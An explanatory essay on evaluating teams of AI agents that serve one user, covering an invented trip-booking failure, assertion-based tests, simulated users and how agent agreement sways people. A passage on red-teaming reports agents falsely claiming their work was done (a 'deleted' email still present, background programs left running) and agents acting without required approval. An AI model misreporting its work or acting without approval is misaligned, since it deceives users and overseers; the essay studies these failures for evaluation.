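# Evaluating a team of AI agents that serves one user: the agents' interactions, the user's results, and which agent is responsible

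## Why testing each agent separately does not test the team

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together. Each agent is a large language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as a web search or a booking service and keeping its own context (the text it has received and produced so far). Several developers now offer such systems to individual users. The user types one request, several agents divide the work and message one another, and the system returns one answer. A developer can test a single agent by giving it many tasks and counting how many it completes. Testing a group takes more than this because the agents write much of one another's input.

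A team is all the agents that work on one user's request, taken as a single system. Many teams have a supervisor, also called an orchestrator, which divides the work, instructs the other agents and usually answers the user. A specialist handles one part of the work and reports to the supervisor. The team's communication structure, or topology, specifies which agents can send messages to which others. The trace records, in order, each agent's inputs, outputs, messages and tool calls during one run.

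Current products organize their agents in several ways. OpenAI offers developers a supervisor with specialists, in which a root agent creates subagents, gives each a bounded task and a separate context, and writes the final answer from their results. By default, at most three subagents work at once, though a subagent can create its own subagents. Microsoft's research tool, Researcher, uses a short chain. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, explains that one model, GPT, plans, searches and drafts a report, and a second, Claude, reviews and refines it. Microsoft calls these "models", though other companies would probably call them "agents".

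In a looser arrangement, agents discuss the task openly. xAI's developer documentation, *Multi Agent*, describes 4 or 16 agents that discuss a query until a leader combines their findings. By default, the user receives only the leader's tool calls and answer. The programming tool Claude Code has an experimental version of this arrangement, which is off by default. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, its agents message each other directly and can share a task list, and the user can open any agent's transcript and message that agent.

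### The trip-booking team

Consider an invented team that books trips. It has a supervisor, a flight agent, a hotel agent and a checker, which reviews the bookings before the supervisor replies. The other three agents can message only the supervisor. A traveller asks for return flights to a two-day conference in Copenhagen and a hotel room for every night there, for no more than €700 in total. Sessions begin at 9:00 on Tuesday and end at 16:00 on Wednesday. One run goes like this:

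1. The supervisor tells the flight agent to book the cheapest return flight that lands before 9:00 on Tuesday and leaves after 18:00 on Wednesday.
2. The flight agent books one for €280. The outbound flight lands at 00:35 on Tuesday. The agent reports an arrival on Tuesday, a departure on Wednesday and the price.
3. The supervisor tells the hotel agent to book a room near the venue from Tuesday to Wednesday, for at most €420.
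4. The hotel agent books one night for €180, with check-in from 15:00 on Tuesday.
5. The supervisor sends the checker the request and a summary of the bookings. The checker confirms that the city is right, that the hotel dates match the flight dates and that the total, €460, is within budget.
6. The supervisor reports a complete trip to the traveller, €240 under budget.

The traveller lands in the middle of the night and has no room until six hours after the conference begins. A room for Monday night would have cost another €180 and brought the total to €640, so the team could have avoided the mistake without exceeding the budget.

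A tester who evaluated each agent separately would probably pass all four. The flight and the hotel each meet their instructions, the supervisor's instructions follow from what it had received, and the checker's comparisons are correct. But the flight agent could have reported the hour, the supervisor could have asked for it, and the checker could have counted the nights. It is not obvious which of these omissions was the decisive error, roughly the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the trip.

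### Agents, interaction and outcome

An evaluator can examine three things in this run. The first is whether each agent does its own job (agent evaluation), which can be tested for the flight agent by giving it a hundred fare searches and counting the correct bookings. The second is how information and work pass between agents (interaction evaluation). The evidence for this is in the trace, where the arrival time appears in the flight agent's tool results but not in any message to anyone else. The third is what the run did for the traveller (the user outcome), including its cost, its delay and any side effects, such as a booking that nobody can cancel.

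Agent scores are useful because they are easy to collect and can reveal serious faults, such as a flight agent that misreads timetables and so spoils most trips. But they are not enough to calculate how often the team succeeds. Suppose that each of the four agents does its job in 95% of separate tests. Multiplying the four rates gives about 81% for the team, but this assumes that the agents fail independently, that any one failure ruins the trip, and that nothing can go wrong except inside an agent. The Copenhagen run is a counterexample to the last assumption. The second is false whenever a checker catches an agent's wrong date and the trip still succeeds. The team's real success rate could therefore be higher or lower than 81%, and even four perfect scores would not guarantee the user a room on Monday night.

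In a separate test, the evaluator writes the hotel agent's instructions, presumably with some care, whereas in the team the supervisor writes them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives an example from Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent sends subagents to search in parallel. Early versions of the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Each search might have looked reasonable by itself, but the lead agent had divided the work badly. Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, so a developer who changes only the supervisor has reason to test the whole team again.

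### Why safe agents can make an unsafe team

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe as a team. Interaction changes how often familiar failures occur and creates failures that a lone agent cannot have. Each agent acts on a partial view of the task, agents judge one another's competence badly, and an early misunderstanding can affect all the work that follows.

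Reid and colleagues list six failure modes, three of which concern information. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes an odd error and the others build on it without questioning it. They imagine a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The purchasing, production and logistics agents then commit a manufacturer to ten times the correct quantity of goods.

Communication can fail even when the message is true. In another invented case, a grid-management agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. A public-communications agent takes this to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation. The remaining failure of this kind, deficient theory of mind, occurs when an agent works from wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do. The Copenhagen trip involves some of both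 failures. "Tuesday" was true but misleading, like "stable", and the flight agent left out the detail that the hotel booking depended on.

Agreement between agents brings two further problems that affect how useful a checker is. Monoculture collapse occurs when agents that run on the same or similar models share a blind spot and fail on the same input. Conformity bias develops during the run, as agents adopt and repeat one another's claims until they reach a consensus that no agent had good grounds for at the start. Running the checker on a different model might reduce the shared blind spots, but it would probably do less to reduce conformity if the checker still reads the other agents' conclusions before it looks at the bookings.

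In the last failure mode, mixed motive dynamics, agents pursue separate targets at the expense of the common goal. A flight agent whose developer scores it only on fares will favour a cheap flight that lands at midnight, even when the extra hotel night costs the traveller more than the fare saves.

A team's exposure to these failures depends partly on its structure. Reid and colleagues rate a supervisor with specialists as less exposed to conformity, deficient theory of mind and mixed motives than a decentralised network whose agents have separate standing tasks. But the supervisor's weaknesses become the whole team's, because specialists generally do not see the full task. For example, the hotel agent in Copenhagen never received the words "every night".

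Reid and colleagues argue from mechanisms and illustrate them with invented cases. They acknowledge that several agents can correct individual errors by voting or by averaging their outputs. Their argument is enough to show that a developer cannot conclude that a team is sound because each agent is. But they do not estimate how often any of the failures happens, so we cannot tell how often that conclusion would be wrong in practice.

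Reid and colleagues consider only agents that one organisation controls. They exclude agents that different organisations or individuals deploy, which may lack common protocols or have opposed aims. Experiments in which several users each have their own agents also do not carry over directly to a team that serves one user. If two travellers' agents compete for the last cheap seat, one traveller's gain is the other's loss, and the evaluator has to decide whose result counts. The trip-booking team serves a single traveller, so a conflict between agents that makes the trip worse is a defect. Agents controlled by one organisation do not always serve one user, however. A company's personnel and finance agents can serve different people, while a single traveller's team might have to negotiate with an airline's agent that it does not control.

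### Predicting a group from its members

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) tested part of this argument by experiment, asking whether models' individual answers predict the answers the same models give as a group. They used the Greatest Good Benchmark, a set of 90 moral statements with which a model rates its agreement from 1 to 7. Forty statements concern harming some people for a greater good, and fifty concern giving everyone's welfare equal weight even when that requires personal sacrifice. They also wrote a reversed version of each statement and reversed the scale to match.

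The study used six models from 2024 and early 2025, most of them small: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3. Each model first answered every statement 12 times alone. Groups of six agents then discussed each statement in a shared chat, speaking in turn for four rounds, and the answers from the last round counted. In some groups all six agents ran on the same model, and in others each ran on a different one. The lone models received the same prompt as the groups, including the claim that they belonged to a group, so that only the exchange of messages would differ. This control seems to have worked, because the first agent to speak in a group, before it had read any other agent's messages, answered much as the lone model did.

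Erisken and colleagues compared a lone model with a group of its copies after four rounds, using six models and two wordings of the statements, for twelve comparisons in total. They write that two thirds of these show a statistically significant difference, but their table lists six clear differences, one borderline and five that are not significant. Most effects were small, below 0.1 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1, and the largest was 0.32, for Llama on the reversed statements. Mixed groups differed more from their members' combined answers on the harm statements, with an effect of 0.42 in the original wording, but the test showed no difference on the reversed harm statements.

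The tests treat the six final answers of a group as independent observations, even though the agents had influenced one another over four rounds, and this overstates the significance of the differences. The tests also pool all 90 statements for each model, so a group's upward shifts on some statements could cancel out its downward shifts on others. The five comparisons without a significant difference are therefore weak evidence that those groups were predictable.

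Erisken and colleagues also had a language model classify the reasons that agents gave for their answers. Deference to the group accounted for 62.8% of the relevant responses in the Claude groups and 0.2% in the Gemini groups. In a different structure, where agents heard about one another only through a supervisor, the share rose from 28.5% to 43.9% when the supervisor had instructions to talk the agents out of their first answers. These percentages come from conditions that encouraged conformity, because the common prompt invited agents to consider the others' views, and Erisken and colleagues had chosen it so that most groups would settle on one answer within four rounds.

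The experiment is only indirect evidence about a team like the one that booked the Copenhagen trip. It shows that conversation alone can move a group away from what its members say separately, at least with these models and on some questions. But its agents had no tools or memory, and they all answered the same question instead of dividing the work. The trip went wrong because one agent held a fact that another needed, which could not happen in the shared-chat groups, where all the agents read the same messages. The moral statements also have no agreed correct answers, so nobody can score a shift in the group's opinion from 4 to 5 on the scale as a better or worse result for a user.

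## Deciding what counts as a good result for the user

Before anyone can count how often a team succeeds, an evaluator has to turn the user's request into conditions that each run either meets or fails. The goal success rate is then the share of runs in which every condition holds. Four conditions seem to cover the request for the Copenhagen trip:

- The outbound flight lands early enough for the traveller to reach the venue by 9:00 on Tuesday.
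- The return flight leaves late enough for the traveller to stay until 16:00 on Wednesday.
- The traveller has a hotel room for every night between landing and leaving.
- The flights and the hotel together cost no more than €700.

The hotel condition is the hardest to write. An evaluator who expects a morning flight might ask for "a room from Tuesday to Wednesday", and the run that left the traveller without a bed would pass. The number of nights depends on the flights, so the condition has to refer to them. The evaluator also has to decide how late a landing can be and still require a room for that night. A landing at 00:35 clearly does, but one at 05:30 might not. It is safer to decide this before looking at any runs, because afterwards the evaluator may be tempted to choose the reading that favours the team.

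The team can meet the conditions in different ways. A run passes if it books a flight that lands at 7:30 on Tuesday with one hotel night, or the midnight flight with two. Many earlier tests compared an agent's actions with a single recorded sequence of correct ones. Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, object that such a test penalises an agent for any valid sequence that the test's designers did not record. Their report, from Amazon's AWS Bedrock service, replaces the recorded sequence with assertions, statements that must be true of a run for it to count as a success.

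### Assertions, simulated users and simulated tools

Each test in the AWS report starts from a scenario, which gives the user's goals and some background. In one travel scenario, a man in Denver wants a return flight to Rochester, Minnesota, from 23 to 30 June, a hotel room for the same dates and an estimate of the trip's total cost, given a budget of $2,500. The scenario comes with the user's first message, which in this case asks only for the flight, and with a list of assertions. The test then has three steps:

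1. A language model plays the user. It sends the first message to the supervisor, then answers questions or makes further requests until it judges that the team has met all the goals, for at most five turns.
2. The agents divide the work as usual, but the tools are simulated. When a specialist tries to book a flight, another language model makes up the booking system's reply, using a description of the tool and the replies it has already given in that run.
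3. A third model acts as judge. It reads the scenario, the trace and the assertions, marks each assertion true or false, and gives a reason.

User-side assertions cover what the user can observe, such as whether the supervisor tells them it has booked a room. System-side assertions cover what the user cannot observe, such as whether the hotel agent called the booking tool with the right dates. A test needs both kinds because a supervisor could satisfy the user-side assertion by announcing a booking that no agent had made.

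Assertions can contain mistakes. In the Rochester scenario, one assertion gives the wrong direction for the flight on 30 June. None requires the trip to cost less than $2,500; the user only has to receive an estimate. Another assertion requires the team to search for flights before booking so that the user can see the options, although seeing them is not one of his listed goals. A run that booked the right flight without this search would fail. One way to find such problems is to try to invent a bad run that would pass and a good run that would fail.

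For the trip-booking team, the user-side assertions might be:

- The supervisor gives the traveller the dates and times of both flights, and they fit the conference sessions.
- The supervisor names the hotel and the dates of the stay, which cover every night between landing and leaving.
- The supervisor gives a total price of no more than €700.

The system-side assertions might be:

- The airline's confirmation shows the flights that the supervisor reported.
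- The hotel's confirmation covers every night between the confirmed landing and departure.
- The confirmed charges match the reported total.
- No other booking or charge remains.

The Copenhagen run fails the hotel assertion on both sides. An evaluator could also require the flight agent to report the landing time to the supervisor. Checking for that message would help explain the failure, but requiring it for success would fail a team whose hotel agent read the time directly from the flight booking. It is probably better to record such messages separately, as evidence about the interaction.

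### Reading the four success rates

Shu and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios each for travel, mortgages and software development. Every agent in their best team ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o was the judge. They calculated four goal success rates.

| Rate | A run counts as a success if | Travel | Mortgages | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | every assertion holds | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
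| User-side | every user-side assertion holds | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| System-side | every system-side assertion holds | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Supervisor | it is an overall success, or the supervisor did its own part reliably | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The supervisor rate cannot be lower than the overall rate, and the gap between them is the share of runs that failed even though the supervisor did its part. In software, the team failed 3 of 30 scenarios but the supervisor passed all 30, so the three failures came from the specialists or the simulated tools. The user-side rate was also 1.00, so a user would have noticed nothing wrong in the conversation.

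The travel team also failed three scenarios with no sign visible to the user, but its supervisor rate was 0.90, so the supervisor had failed to do its part in all three. From the overall rates alone, a developer would have no reason to treat the two teams differently. The supervisor rates give the developer reason to start with the specialists and tools for the software team and with the supervisor for the travel team, but they don't show which specialist or tool was responsible.

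A single agent with the same model and all the specialists' tools had overall success rates of 0.60 in travel, 0.80 in mortgages and 0.53 in software. The comparison was not at equal budgets, because users waited roughly two to three times as long for each reply from the team (31 seconds against 14 in travel, 24 against 9 in mortgages and 169 against 53 in software). The single agent also had to meet assertions that Shu and colleagues had written for the team and then reworded. With 30 scenarios in each domain, the rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 27 successes out of 30 is about 0.74 to 0.97, and the team's lead in mortgages is three scenarios.

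An overall rate also depends on how many assertions the evaluator writes, because a run fails if any assertion is false. If each assertion independently holds in 98% of runs, a scenario with four assertions succeeds about 92% of the time, and one with seven about 87%. The software scenarios had 7.5 assertions on average and the travel scenarios 4.6, so equal rates of 0.90 do not mean that the two teams were equally good.

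These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use. The *MACS* benchmark in maseval, a software library for testing multi-agent systems, reproduces the four rates and lets the tester choose newer models to simulate the user and the tools and to serve as the judge. It also reports partial rates, which presumably give credit for the assertions that hold in a failed run.

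All of these rates depend on the judge. Shu and colleagues checked their judge on ninety conversations from an earlier version of the system, which used older models. Three people assessed each conversation without seeing the assertions. The judge agreed with their majority view in 77% to 100% of conversations, depending on the domain and the rate. Agreement was lowest for the supervisor rate in software. That rate was the basis for concluding that the three software failures arose outside the supervisor, so the conclusion is less certain than a score of 1.00 suggests.

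High agreement can also mean little when nearly every run succeeds. In mortgages, the judge passed 90% of conversations, the human majority passed 97%, and they agreed on 87%. If each domain had thirty conversations, the judge failed three, the human majority failed one, and they disagreed about four, so they did not agree on any failure. The evidence that the judge matches people is much better for overall success in software, where the judge and the human majority each failed about a quarter of the conversations and agreed on 97%.

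### Errors by the simulated user

A simulated user can spoil a test by straying from the goal it was given. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *PIPA*, an evaluation protocol since renamed AURA. They used τ-bench, where an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop and a program checks the result. GPT-4o played the customer. They compared each of GPT-4o's messages in 50 airline conversations with its instructions, and found that it departed from them in 11 conversations.

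Some of these customers contradicted their instructions. One was not supposed to remember its reservation number and at first said so, but it made up several numbers when the agent insisted. Others left out details, including one that never requested an extra carry-on bag, even when the agent asked whether it needed anything else. Kim and colleagues also found customers that misread their instructions or did not follow up when the agent ignored a request for particular seats.

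Some of these departures can change the score. If the test expects an extra bag in the final booking but the simulated user never asks for one, the agent fails. For the Copenhagen trip, a simulated traveller that left out the 9:00 start could make a good team fail. Kim and colleagues needed people to read the conversations because a language model used as a judge missed many of these errors, but they consider human review too expensive to do routinely.

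Newer simulated users may follow their instructions more closely. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, used GPT-5.4 nano to play the user on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, an older set of dialogue tasks. They count a conversation as valid if the user states or confirms everything the agent needs to know and stays natural, consistent and focused on its goal, without obstructing the agent or repeating itself too much. With an ordinary simulated user, between 86% and 100% of conversations were valid at the first attempt, depending on the task set and the agent. They discarded the invalid conversations and ran them again. This precaution is sensible, but the validity judgements came from language models, which may have missed some errors, as the judge in Kim and colleagues' study did.

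A simulated user can follow its instructions and still make the test too easy. Language models trained as assistants tend to be cooperative, and Sharma and colleagues argue that this leads testers to overestimate agents. For each task, they searched for behavior that made the user as difficult as possible without changing its goal. Such a user might reveal information late or press the agent on unresolved points. On 50 shop tasks, an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 59% of conversations with the ordinary user and 38% with the difficult one.

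Sharma and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would succeed four times out of four on the same task. Each task was run five times, and the estimate is the share of the five possible sets of four runs in which every run succeeded. A task with four successes therefore scores 0.8 for average success but only 0.2 on this stricter measure. On the stricter measure, the same agent fell from 32% to 10%. These results come from a search for difficult users, so they do not estimate how the agent would do with a typical customer. But a traveller who books every business trip through the same team has reason to care about repeated success as well as the average.

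How much the user's manner matters depends on the task. In *HAS-BENCH*, a benchmark of 397 tasks that people and agents do together, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three personalities for the simulated users in each domain, keeping the tasks and the agents' model (GPT-4.1) the same. Success with the best and worst personalities differed by 63 percentage points in bargaining and 33 in research, but by less than 7 in airline, retail and telecom service. Booking a trip on a fixed budget is probably closer to the service tasks, though a traveller who keeps weighing the hotel against the fare might make it more like bargaining.

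### False reports and unsafe actions

An evaluator who reads only the team's final message has to trust the team's account of its own work. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, gives reasons not to trust that account. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it reset its email program and then claimed that the secret was gone. But the agent's owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website, and he had to set up the agent's email again.

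In another case, a researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file. The agent started two background programs with no instruction to stop and said the setup was complete. A test that checked only whether the monitoring had started would count this as a success and miss the programs still running.

These individual cases do not show how often agents make such mistakes. The researchers were looking for failures, and their setup did not follow the security recommendations of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. Still, one false report is enough to show that an evaluator should check the final state directly, for example in the airline's booking record, rather than rely on the agents' description of it.

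The AWS tests cannot check whether a booking exists, because a language model makes up the booking system's replies and there is no reservation outside the trace to look up. The tests can show whether an agent made the right tool call. To check the booking itself, a developer needs at least a trial version of a booking system with its own database.

The evaluator has to compare the report with the request as well as with the bookings. In the Copenhagen run, every booking the supervisor had on record was real, but the trip was not complete.

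The final state can also be good even when an agent has acted unsafely. Suppose the hotel agent sends the traveller's passport details to five hotels to compare prices, then books one of them. The bookings look the same as they would after a careful run. Wu and colleagues therefore define two safety measures. Safety Rate depends on whether the final state meets the task's safety conditions, while Action Safety Rate counts a run as safe only if every action the agents took was safe. The hotel agent's run would probably count as safe on the first measure but not the second.

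Wu and colleagues also tested 35 tasks in which agents needed a simulated person's permission for certain actions. Their Safety Rate counted a run as safe only if no protected action went ahead without approval. It was 51% when the person could only answer the agents' questions, 54% when the person could only comment on their work, and 100% when the person could approve or block actions. Similarly, a trip-booking team that asks good questions about hotels may still pay for one without permission, so the evaluator should test for approval separately.

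### Task success and satisfaction

A run can meet every condition and still annoy the user with needless questions or a long wait. Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to read pairs of conversations between agents and simulated customers and choose the more satisfactory one. When the two agents had completed the same share of tasks overall, readers tended to prefer the one that scored better on most measures of conduct, such as following the company's rules and keeping to what the customer had asked for. When the agents had the same average score across all measures, readers tended to prefer the one that completed more tasks. Conduct and task completion both seem to matter, but the agents were matched on their averages, so a pair could still contain one success and one failure, and the readers had no stake in the conversations they judged.

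Ratings from people doing real work are better evidence, but few people give them. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users of OpenHands, a programming agent. After each piece of work, the interface asked the user for a rating from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, which left 1,747 rated sessions with an average of 4.07 stars.

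Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings from features such as the user's tone, the agent's mistakes and whether the agent had saved code to the project near the end of the session. Their method, PULSE, then estimates average satisfaction with each version of the agent as follows:

*average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)*

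The weight λ depends on how well the predictions track the real ratings. If the model predicts half a star too high everywhere, the error appears in both averages inside the brackets and cancels out. The method narrowed the confidence intervals by almost 40% compared with using the ratings alone. It assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, which was only roughly true because users who left ratings had sent more messages.

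User satisfaction did not follow the benchmark scores. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven programming benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven corresponding kinds of task. Four out of seven is close to an even split, so the result suggests that a benchmark lead may not carry over to users, but it is weaker evidence that users want the opposite of what benchmarks measure. The study covered one programming agent, so its findings may not apply to a team of agents that books trips.

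Simulated users do not seem to be a good substitute for human users in collecting these ratings. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared the two, and the simulated users were more willing to accept a single solution, particularly when planning recipes. Human users gave practical usefulness lower scores than detail or variety in most scenarios, apparently because they wanted plans they could carry out.

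Real users have a different weakness as judges because they can rate only what they know at the time. The Copenhagen traveller would probably have given the trip five stars on seeing a complete plan at €240 under budget, but one star after landing. A rating given as soon as the team replies is therefore useful evidence about the conversation but poor evidence about the trip.

### Outcomes to record

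Changes in the user's own judgement need separate tests. For each run of the trip-booking team, an evaluator could record six other outcomes:

- **Result:** whether each condition of the request holds, according to the airline's and the hotel's own records.
- **Cost:** what the traveller pays for the trip, and what the run costs in model and tool use.
- **Delay:** how long the traveller waits for each reply and for the finished booking.
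- **Side effects:** any extra charges, bookings, messages or running programs that the team leaves behind, and any action it took without the approval it needed.
- **Truth of the final report:** whether each claim in the supervisor's message agrees with the bookings and with the request.
- **Satisfaction:** the traveller's rating when the reply arrives, and again after the trip.

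## How several agents affect the user's judgement

Some teams, such as Claude Code's experimental ones, show the user the agents' messages as well as the final answer. The agents' agreement, arguments and changes of mind may then also affect what the user believes, whether or not the answer is right. This matters most when the user still has a decision to make, such as whether to accept a hotel the team recommends.

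### What agreement is worth

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a hotel is within walking distance of the conference, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. They therefore agree on 37% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time (0.343 / 0.370). If the agents are copies that always give the same answer, they agree on every question, and a unanimous answer looks the same to the user but is right only 70% of the time.

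Real agents probably fall somewhere between copies and fully independent agents. A unanimous answer is right about 84% of the time if the agents behave as copies on a fifth of questions and independently on the rest, and about 76% of the time if they behave as copies on half. The user can't tell from one answer which case applies, but a developer with many answers can, because independent agents of this accuracy would disagree on 63% of questions and copies would never disagree.

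Agents can agree without having reached their conclusions independently, because they run on the same model, read the same web page or rely on one another's reports. In the Copenhagen run, a traveller watching the messages would have seen several agents agree on the dates when only one had looked at the flight. Discussion can also make agents less independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), repeated debate among language models improved accuracy only slightly and made unanimous errors more common.

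### Advice from one, three or five AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use this kind of advice. The 348 adult participants came from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and each judged 50 cases of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. For each case, they gave an answer and a confidence rating, read the AIs' advice, and then answered again. The advisers were decision trees, a simple kind of prediction model, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o wrote the explanations of their predictions.

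Before the advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. In the main study, 260 of them had one, three or five advisers. Final accuracy was significantly higher with three advisers than with one on the income task (a mean of about 74%, compared with 71%) and the dating task (a median of 68%, compared with 64%). The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers did not significantly beat one on any task. On the dating task, even the median participant with three advisers scored below the 70% they could have reached by copying a single adviser every time.

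Agreement within the panel had a larger effect on what people did. The table covers cases where participants had three advisers and their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel's answer | Switched to a two-to-one majority's answer | Kept a right answer when a unanimous panel was wrong | Kept a right answer when a two-to-one majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
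| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Participants gave up most of their right answers when all three advisers were wrong, but kept most of them when one adviser dissented. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after divided advice. With five advisers, a single dissenter made participants switch answers less often on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the reduction on the income task was not significant. A three-to-two split did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

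These comparisons probably overstate the effect of agreement itself, because Tsuchiya and Baba grouped the cases by how the models divided instead of assigning agreement at random. A case on which all the models agree may also look clearer to a person, who would then be more willing to accept the advice.

### The same arguments from more agents

Each extra adviser in that experiment could bring a new prediction and a new reason. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, the agents presented the same scripted arguments in the same order, whether there were one, three or five of them. The 93 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with the agents, which agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

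When the agents disagreed with the participants, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. The difference, about 0.7 standard deviations, is fairly large, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had only some thirty people. Five agents did not move people significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that some participants may have resisted five agents because they felt their freedom to choose was threatened. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

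When the agents agreed with participants, the participants' views became more extreme with five agents than with three. But neither group differed significantly from the one-agent group, so this is weak evidence that a team polarises people more than a single agent does.

Participants also felt more pressure to agree with five agents than with one (3.8 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale for the first topic, and 3.7 against 2.9 for the second). But they did not report that five agents influenced them more as a source of information. Some of the pressure may have come from a separate host agent that ran the discussion. One participant felt like an outsider when the host announced that the other agents all agreed.

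### Agents that change their minds

An agent can also influence the user by appearing to be persuaded. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), an agent running on GPT-4.1 encouraged 480 people to improve their eating habits, with 120 people in each of four conditions. In the control condition, the participant talked only to the persuader. In the other three, a second agent joined as another target of persuasion and began by expressing doubts. In the first of these, the second agent had a friendly chat with the participant beforehand and gave in at the third of five turns. In the second, it gave in without the earlier chat. In the third, it had the chat but never gave in.

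Sasaki and Inaba measured the difference, on a five-point scale, between participants' eating habits beforehand and the habits they wanted afterwards. Attitudes changed 0.63 points more when the second agent chatted and gave in than when it chatted and held out. But they changed 0.36 points less with the agent that chatted and held out than with no second agent. These figures imply that, compared with having no second agent, attitudes changed about 0.27 points more with a persuaded agent that chatted and about 0.16 points less with a persuaded agent that didn't. Neither of these last two differences was significant. The experiment is good evidence that seeing an agent resist persuasion makes people harder to persuade, but despite the paper's title, it does not establish that seeing an agent give in makes them easier to persuade.

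Participants' ratings of their own acceptance jumped at the third turn, just as the second agent gave in, which is consistent with conformity. However, participants gave these ratings after the conversation. Before the conversation, they had practised judging whether an agent accepted persuasion, which may have made them unusually attentive to the second agent's change of mind.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people converse with three GPT-4o agents. Either all three agents opposed the participant, one did throughout, or one did at first and the other two joined it later. On factual questions, unanimous opposition changed opinions more than opposition that spread gradually, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations at different points in the conversation. By the end, however, gradual spread had raised confidence more than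 opposition from a single agent had, by 0.77 standard deviations. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like growing evidence even when the agents have added none.

The measure of opinion change includes movement in either direction, so a large average change need not mean that the agents persuaded most people. Of the 41 people whom all the agents opposed on a factual question, ten moved towards the agents' view, seven became firmer in their own, and 24 went back and forth.

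### Why the findings differ

Findings conflict on whether people treat agreement among AIs as evidence that an answer is correct. Song and colleagues found that a larger group exerted more social pressure but was no more influential as a source of information. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that their participants did take agreement as a sign of correctness. The tasks may explain much of this difference, because Tsuchiya and Baba used questions about income and reoffending, which have right answers, while Song and colleagues used opinions about video games, most of which do not. Lee and Lee compared both kinds of question in one experiment and found that the pattern of agreement mattered more on factual questions than on questions of value.

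The extra agents also contributed different things in the two experiments. In Song and colleagues' experiment, they only repeated what a single agent would have said, so participants had good reason not to count them as further evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba's decision trees were at least partly independent, so someone who switches to their majority may be making a sensible inference rather than giving in to pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that both happened, but their evidence for pressure is weak. They correlated switching with how much pressure participants felt and how intelligent they thought the AIs were, and only 3 of the 18 correlations were significant.

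Participants in that experiment reported little pressure, averaging between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the number of advisers made no significant difference. Tsuchiya and Baba gave another 88 participants three advisers with names, photographs and a conversational tone, and neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly. Song and colleagues' agents exerted more pressure, and the conversation itself seems a likelier cause than the agents' names and cartoon faces, since the agents replied to the participant and a host pointed out the majority.

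The effect of five agents is also unsettled. In *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), participants who discussed two paintings with five agents changed their opinions significantly more than those who spoke to one. People may hold weaker opinions about a painting than about self-driving cars, and so have less reason to resist. Song and colleagues' groups may also have been too small to detect an effect of five agents. These results therefore don't establish that three is the best number.

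All these experiments used short sessions, so they could not detect effects that build up over months. As in Erisken and colleagues' experiment, the agents all worked on the same question instead of dividing the work. A traveller may therefore react differently to the checker's approval than these participants did to a unanimous panel.

### Measuring the effect on the user

An evaluator can test a particular team by asking users for a decision before and after they see the agents' advice. The traveller might choose between two hotels, then choose again after the team recommends one. The evaluator needs to know the right choice and to include enough cases where the agents agree on the wrong one. These cases may be rare in an ordinary sample, and a high average accuracy would hide them.

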